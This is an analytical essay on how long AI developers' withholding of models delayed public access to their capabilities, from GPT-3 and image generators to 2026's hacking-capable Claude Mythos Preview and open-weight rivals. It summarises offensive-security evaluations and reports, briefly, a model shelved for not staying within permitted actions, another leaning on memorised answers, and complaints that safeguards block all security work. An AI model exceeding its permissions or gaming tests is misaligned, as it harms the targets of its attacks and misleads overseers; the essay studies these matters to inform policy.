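The open response also didn't lead the largest companies to release their models openly. Solaiman found that up to 2022, models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be open, while larger ones from big companies tended to be closed. OpenAI usually offered limited access to its models, and most of the fully closed systems came from Google and DeepMind.

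### Image generators in 2022

Substitutes for withheld image generators appeared much faster. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022 and admitted users from a waiting list. In May Google announced a similar system, Imagen, but released neither the model nor a public demonstration, citing possible misuse and offensive material in the training data. Stability AI, a London start-up, opened its generator, Stable Diffusion, to users in August. According to Solaiman, the model's weights leaked 12 days later.

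The leak can't have made much difference, because Stability AI published the weights on 22 August. Outsiders could download a substitute for DALL-E 2 after four and a half months and a substitute for Imagen after three, compared with 23 months for GPT-3. People who only wanted to make pictures could use Midjourney, a hosted service, from July.

The main reason for the difference was size. Stable Diffusion has about a billion weights, less than 1% as many as GPT-3. Stability AI reported using 150,000 A100 chip-hours to train it, about a ninth of the chip-hours that Meta's training of OPT-175B took up, and its chief executive put the cost at $600,000. The method also helped. Many earlier image generators worked directly on pixels, and a colour picture 512 pixels square contains 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion first compresses the picture to 16,384 numbers, a forty-eighth as many, and does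 most of its computation on those.

Stable Diffusion's small size also made its release more useful, because the model could run on a good home graphics card, while GPT-3 needed several data-centre chips. Users could generate ten pictures and keep the best, so even a generator somewhat worse than DALL-E 2 was an adequate substitute.

The other ingredients were already public. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, had published billions of links to images with captions, and Google had trained Imagen partly on an earlier LAION collection. Academic researchers had published the compression method in December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2. OpenAI itself had released CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, before it restricted DALL-E 2. LAION used CLIP to choose its images, and Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to interpret the user's description.

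OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list in late September 2022, five weeks after Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. OpenAI said improvements in its safety systems had made this possible. But by then anyone with a suitable computer could already generate images without joining the list, and the wait was driving potential customers to competitors.

### ChatGPT and Google's change of course

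On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot based on an improved relative of GPT-3. Google had demonstrated LaMDA 18 months earlier. Google's caution kept a capable general chatbot from the public for at most those 18 months, since LaMDA would probably have needed more work before a general release.

CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that a company of Google's size had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation. The same month, according to *The New York Times*, Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bard first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which Google had kept from the general public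 for nearly two years.

The earlier ethical concerns may still have been sincere. Once people could use ChatGPT, withholding LaMDA did little to protect them from the dangers of chatbots, and it caused Google to lose users. But Google still had to decide whether its product was good enough, and Bloomberg reported that some employees who tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it. Competition seems to have changed both what Google could achieve by waiting and how much risk it would accept.

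ChatGPT also made Google less willing to publish its research. *The Washington Post* reported that in February 2023 Dean told his researchers that Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. Competitors got less information about how Google's models worked, even as the public got access to them.

### Secret methods and open weights

OpenAI made a similar change in March 2023, when it left the model's size, hardware, training compute and details of the training text out of its GPT-4 report. It cited competition and safety as reasons. Two months later, Google's PaLM 2 report also omitted the model's size. All nine developers in Cottier's study had published such details.

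In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, which Google had formed by merging its two main AI laboratories, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers said they often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish, and the laboratory was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use or results that made its Gemini models look bad. These reasons are commercial, unlike Irving's reason for withholding Gopher. The embargo delays a follower by at most six months for each method, and by less if someone else discovers and publishes the same method sooner.

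Rivals could still learn from what the products did. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning and did not publish the training method, but it published charts showing that the model improved with more trial-and-error training and more time to reason before answering. DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later, and in January 2025 it published the weights and method of the finished version, R1. Given the short gap, DeepSeek had probably begun work before OpenAI's announcement, so o1 may have confirmed DeepSeek's approach more than inspired it.

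Google and OpenAI released the weights of some models while publishing less about their methods. Google released the first Gemma models, with two and seven billion weights, in February 2024 and said it had built them with the same research and technology as Gemini. It kept the weights of the much larger Gemini models private. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It said the larger one roughly matched o4-mini, a hosted model it had released less than four months earlier. Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private.

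OpenAI again had mixed motives with its gpt-oss models. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" about open-source AI, which suggests that competition influenced the decision to release the models' weights. In July 2025 he postponed the release for more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back. The models came out about three weeks later than planned. This is one of the few delays in this period that outsiders can date and that a developer attributed specifically to caution. However, Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the delay, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to improve its models first.

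### Cottier's forecasts against the record

In late 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that in every later year, the publication decisions of the three leading language-model developers would be more closed on average than they were then. He was clearly right by 2023 if "publication" means explaining how a model works. The forecast largely fails if publication means letting people use a model, since the public can now use OpenAI's and Google's best general models but could not use PaLM at all in 2022. The leading developers have also released more weights than in 2022, though not those of their strongest models.

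He was 65% confident that Google would openly publish fewer of its best language models. Google had published the large models T5 and, in 2021, Switch Transformer. It did not publish the weights of any leading Gemini model through 2025, so the forecast was correct, although Google had already withheld LaMDA and PaLM when he made it.

Cottier suggested that Meta might stay within a year of the frontier and deliberately share its models. Meta did this until 2024, and by 2025 Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had largely taken over that role.

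He thought it more than 50% likely that this open competition would have shrunk substantially after five years, in late 2027, either because the leaders had moved too far ahead for anyone to copy them or because open developers had decided their own models were too dangerous to publish. By the end of 2025, neither had happened.

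## Models withheld for their hacking ability in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that only selected organisations would get access because the model was so good at breaking into computers. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of unpublished flaws in widely used software, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had mostly had to imagine how people might misuse GPT-2. Government institutes tested Mythos Preview and several substitutes on the same tasks, so outsiders can estimate how long the restriction kept the model's abilities from different groups.

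### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven initial partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also joined at the start. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

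An attacker needs both a flaw in the target and an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to crash the target or take control of it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as a main reason for the restriction. In one experiment, its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the experiment was repeated.

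The model also reduced the skill and money an attacker would need. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a program and had a working exploit the next morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine remotely.

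The model's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, not from training it to hack. Rival developers were pursuing the same improvements, so Carlini and colleagues expected similar models to become widely available. They presented the restriction as a head start for defenders.

Anthropic may have had other motives. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, though he thought the caution was justified. Anthropic was also short of chips that spring and might have struggled to serve the model to the public. Willison's evidence of the danger included accounts from the maintainers of Linux and of curl, a common data-transfer tool, who were already receiving many accurate bug reports written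 by AI. Publicly available models had probably produced many of those reports, so the ability to *find* flaws was spreading before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made the best-known forecast of how long the head start would last. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, he predicted that open-weight models would catch up "in bug finding" in about six months, or around early October. After that, he expected every ransomware criminal to be able to find and use new flaws without leaving traces for the police.

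In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies might release them without safeguards. Unlike Stamos, who was predicting what anyone could download, Anthropic was predicting what many companies would have built.

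### Substitutes that customers could rent

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly protected networks.

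OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later counted 3 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

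GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, the skill that had most worried Anthropic. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) collects results from two tests. On ExploitBench, a Chrome test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 40.7. In an academic test with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. OpenAI also restricted high-risk hacking requests in the public version of GPT-5.5 and offered a less restricted version only to vetted security professionals. Vetted security firms therefore had a fairly good substitute for Mythos Preview after 16 days, but most other people did not.

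On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic made a model of the same class, Fable 5, generally available with added safeguards. A week earlier, it had said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for such a release. Fable 5's safeguards seem to have sacrificed precision for strength. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, the founders of the security company Hacktron, complain that Fable blocks anything related to security. After two months, ordinary customers therefore had access to most of what the new class of model could do, but little of its hacking ability.

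The US government then issued an export-control directive that suspended access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned around the start of July, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Customers had to wait again, this time because of a government order rather than Anthropic's own decision.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete the 32-step attack. Moonshot published the weights around 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI had already tested the hosted version, and their results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

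Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models at the time. A model with a true success rate of 30%, like Mythos Preview's in April, would finish at most one of ten attempts about 15% of the time, so the number of full completions does not clearly separate the two models. The average number of steps suggests that Kimi K3 was weaker and much closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview.

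The gap between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview is clearer on ExploitBench, where they scored about 32 and 57. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, so their assessment is preliminary. In those tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The Chinese developer Z.ai came closer to Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3. It had trained the model specifically to find flaws by having it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, and it gave selected security partners access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai acknowledged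 that it could not control how people used or altered the model once the weights were public.

Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of six. Judging by this test, anyone could download a model about as good as Mythos Preview roughly 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced.

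| Substitute | Available in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 | About level on short tasks, weaker at exploits |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 | Same class, but blocks most hacking requests |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | About 27 July | 111 | Much weaker at exploits |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | About 28 August | 143 | About level at complete exploits in Anthropic's test |

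A model as good as April's best was still behind the best in August. In the institutes' July tests, the leading American models gained full control of the target for 49% of the flaws on average, compared with about 14% of attempts for Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. The gap is large, though the set-ups may differ. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 was released about four months after late April, so the estimate is consistent with a model of roughly Mythos Preview's class. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months would make GLM-5.3 somewhat weaker than that.

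GLM-5.3 still trailed leading closed models by a wide margin on longer attacks. The testing company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios that required planning and carrying out a multistage attack, and it completed three at least once. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, completed none, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, although the scenarios were not identical.

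Some of GLM-5.3's success may also have come from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. It found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change without understanding why it is dangerous. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) notes that Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too. ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws, so memory may have helped both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview there.

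In one session with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine that were previously unknown, so it could not have memorised them. It combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of the model's time and $20.40. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open-weight rivals as dangerous, but its tests also made a free model look about as good as an expensive one it was selling.

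Stamos's forecast therefore came true about five weeks early if he meant that open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview, but it did not come true if he meant the best closed models in October. The tests also don't support his prediction that every ransomware criminal would by then be finding and using new flaws.

### Claims of parity in November

In November *Wired* covered tests by Vals AI, an evaluation company, in which a downloadable DeepSeek model came close to an OpenAI model that only approved customers can use. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's model met 73%. According to the-geek.ru, these figures are averages over two simulated networks.

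In the harder test, the model had to break into one company's network in order to reach another's. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 27 of the 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's open-weight model met 21 (68%). If the averages give the two tests equal weight, OpenAI's model scored about 75% on the easier test and DeepSeek's about 78%, so DeepSeek's model was well behind only on the harder attack. AISI found the same pattern in June's GLM-5.2, which did better on short tasks than on a long attack. Neither outlet gives a score for GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model that OpenAI announced on 5 November and described as a major advance.

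Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) counts refusals as failures, which can make weaker models appear to have caught up with stronger ones. Models have to find an input that crashes a program or write a patch that stops a crash. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came 45th out of 48 with 41%, far behind Kimi K3 at 75% and GLM-5.3 at 72%, although it had completed nine of ten attack scenarios in Irregular's tests. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 55% in its ordinary version and 75% in the version for verified security professionals.

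The ranking helps a security team choose a model that will do the work it needs, since a model that refuses is no help. It is weak evidence of which laboratory has the most capable model, and its tasks cover only one kind of flaw. It also omits Mistral Large 4, the open-weight model from October, so it cannot show how long before or after the other models that one reached a given level of hacking ability.

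A Security, an Israeli company, created new web applications with planted flaws so that models could not rely on memorised answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, equal to or better than all five closed models in the test. Those five were ordinary commercial models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is good evidence that defenders can check a website without special access, but it does not compare open-weight models with the ones that developers were holding back.

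### Tiers of access

By autumn, the leading developers had mostly stopped withholding whole models and instead restricted their hacking functions. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after it classed the model's hacking ability as Critical under its own safety rules. The general version refuses advanced hacking requests, but approved security teams can apply for less restricted access through a programme called Daybreak. Access to GPT-6 Cyber is more limited. OpenAI said in November that the model was available to selected Daybreak Red customers and that it would expand access over time. Early users included Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco.

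Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted who could use it. By 5 November, Vals had tested the model on CyberBench, where it ranked third with 78%. The version Vals tested cannot have refused many of the benchmark's requests, because CyberBench counts refusals as failures.

Anthropic replaced Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October, nearly six months after Glasswing's launch. Security professionals can now apply for one of the program's three tiers, which include newer models such as Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's members moved to a tier called Specialized Access.

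On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had instead shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do. Checking customers' identities doesn't solve that problem, since an honest customer's model might still attack somebody else's computer.

Shelving a model also affects diffusion differently from restricting it to partners. Anthropic's partners already had Mythos Preview, so its restriction affected how quickly other people got the same capability. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6.1 Astra, so postponing the release also postponed everything that would have followed from it, including any distillation by rivals. If a rival released an equivalent in December and OpenAI released Astra in February, the public would have waited two months longer than with an October release.

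### What defenders did with the time

By 2 June Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. The company now saw checking, reporting and fixing the flaws as the main difficulty. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April, software maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic itself had found. Anthropic had deliberately slowed the process by having experts check each report, to avoid swamping maintainers.

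Mosk made the most careful attempt to measure how the firms used their access. He compared monthly disclosures of flaws in the products of 13 Glasswing firms, including IBM, which joined in May, with those for 267 Chinese firms. The Chinese firms could not have joined because Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from all its models. After the launch, the Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', an increase of about 36 per firm per month. High-impact disclosures rose by about 150%.

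Most of that increase may have causes other than Mythos Preview. The Chinese firms could not use any of the leading American models, while the Glasswing firms could use GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's public models as well as Mythos Preview. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, the increase shrank to about 40%, according to a summary quoted by Mediafax. That figure is probably closer to what Mythos Preview added to publicly available tools. But this comparison covers only two months after the launch, ending in May, because some of the 26 firms may have joined the programme in June.

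Independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, also complicate both comparisons. Many earn bounties for reporting flaws in large companies' products. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Some of that work raised disclosures in the comparison groups, which would make the effect on the Glasswing firms look smaller than it was. Companies outside the programme therefore also got some benefit from it.

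Mosk found no sign that the additional disclosures helped attackers. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosures rise from 1,000 to 2,200 and attackers exploit 14 flaws either way, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.6%. The larger number of disclosures could therefore explain most of the fall.

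The result is still encouraging, since attackers could have used the extra disclosures as a list of targets. Mosk interprets it to mean that the model found flaws that attackers had not yet found. But nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would ever have found. Mosk's data on attacks also come from catalogues that include only attacks that somebody has noticed and reported.

The fixes are harder to assess than the discoveries. Mosk found that the firms took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. He measured the time from when a firm reserves an official identifier for a flaw to when it publishes the record, so his figures leave out flaws still waiting for publication. The 13 firms published 36 more flaws per firm each month than they otherwise would have, or about 470 in total. Publishing 10,000 at that rate would take about 21 months, although other partners found some of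 the 10,000 and companies do not publish every flaw they fix. Even a published fix protects only the users who install it, and Mosk has no data on installations.

The delay between discovery and publication also makes the wave of critical disclosures in October 2026 hard to interpret. Carlini and colleagues promised that, within 135 days of Anthropic reporting a flaw, they would reveal its details. The details of a flaw reported on 2 June could therefore stay secret until 15 October. The wave may partly come from defenders finishing work they began in spring and partly from newer models, including open-weight ones, finding new flaws, but the number of disclosures doesn't show how much each contributed.

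Defenders outside the programme benefited less from the delay. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it. Pedhapati and colleagues object most to developers quietly making a model less useful for security work, because they then cannot tell whether the model is weak or restricted. They tested open-weight models partly to avoid depending on such decisions, and found them only slightly behind the best closed ones.

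A developer who writes as jyn, in *a year to fix security*, credits Glasswing and Daybreak with a great deal of good. But jyn thinks defenders are running out of time, because GLM-5.3-Flash now lets an attacker run attacks repeatedly with hardly any human involvement. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders with access to the closed ones. Defenders without access cannot prepare in the same way, and many had to wait until attackers could download the same tools.

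### How much of the delay came from caution

If Anthropic had not been cautious, it would probably have sold access to Mythos Preview in April and kept the weights private, as it does with its other Claude models. People who needed to run a model on their own machines would still have waited for GLM-5.3, so caution mainly delayed those who would have used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's servers.

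Ordinary customers waited at most 63 days for Fable 5, and less if GPT-5.5 was good enough. People who wanted to write exploits and could not pass a security check waited up to 143 days, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The 143 days are an upper limit on the effect of caution, since Anthropic would have monitored requests and banned some attackers even if it had not withheld the model. A state agency with good models or hackers of its own may have lost little or no time.

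The evidence does not show that Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview prevented attacks. Mosk compared firms that had the model during the restriction with firms that did not. The Glasswing firms' extra disclosures are evidence that access helps defenders, but a general release in April would have given those firms the same tool. Whether the restriction helped also depends on what attackers would have done with the model. Carlini and colleagues thought attackers might gain more than defenders in the short run, which is plausible given how few of the flaws had patches, but nobody has tested it.

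It is also unclear whether restricting Mythos Preview slowed the open-weight developers. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Fable, as the US president's science adviser alleges, selling Mythos Preview in April might have given Moonshot similar outputs to train on two months sooner. But Z.ai could have used its practice environments to train GLM-5.3 to find flaws without any outputs from Anthropic's models. Anthropic's announcement may also have encouraged competitors by showing that AI models could write exploits this well, much as GPT-3's success encouraged DeepMind and Google. Public records do not show when or why Z.ai began training GLM-5.3 to hack.
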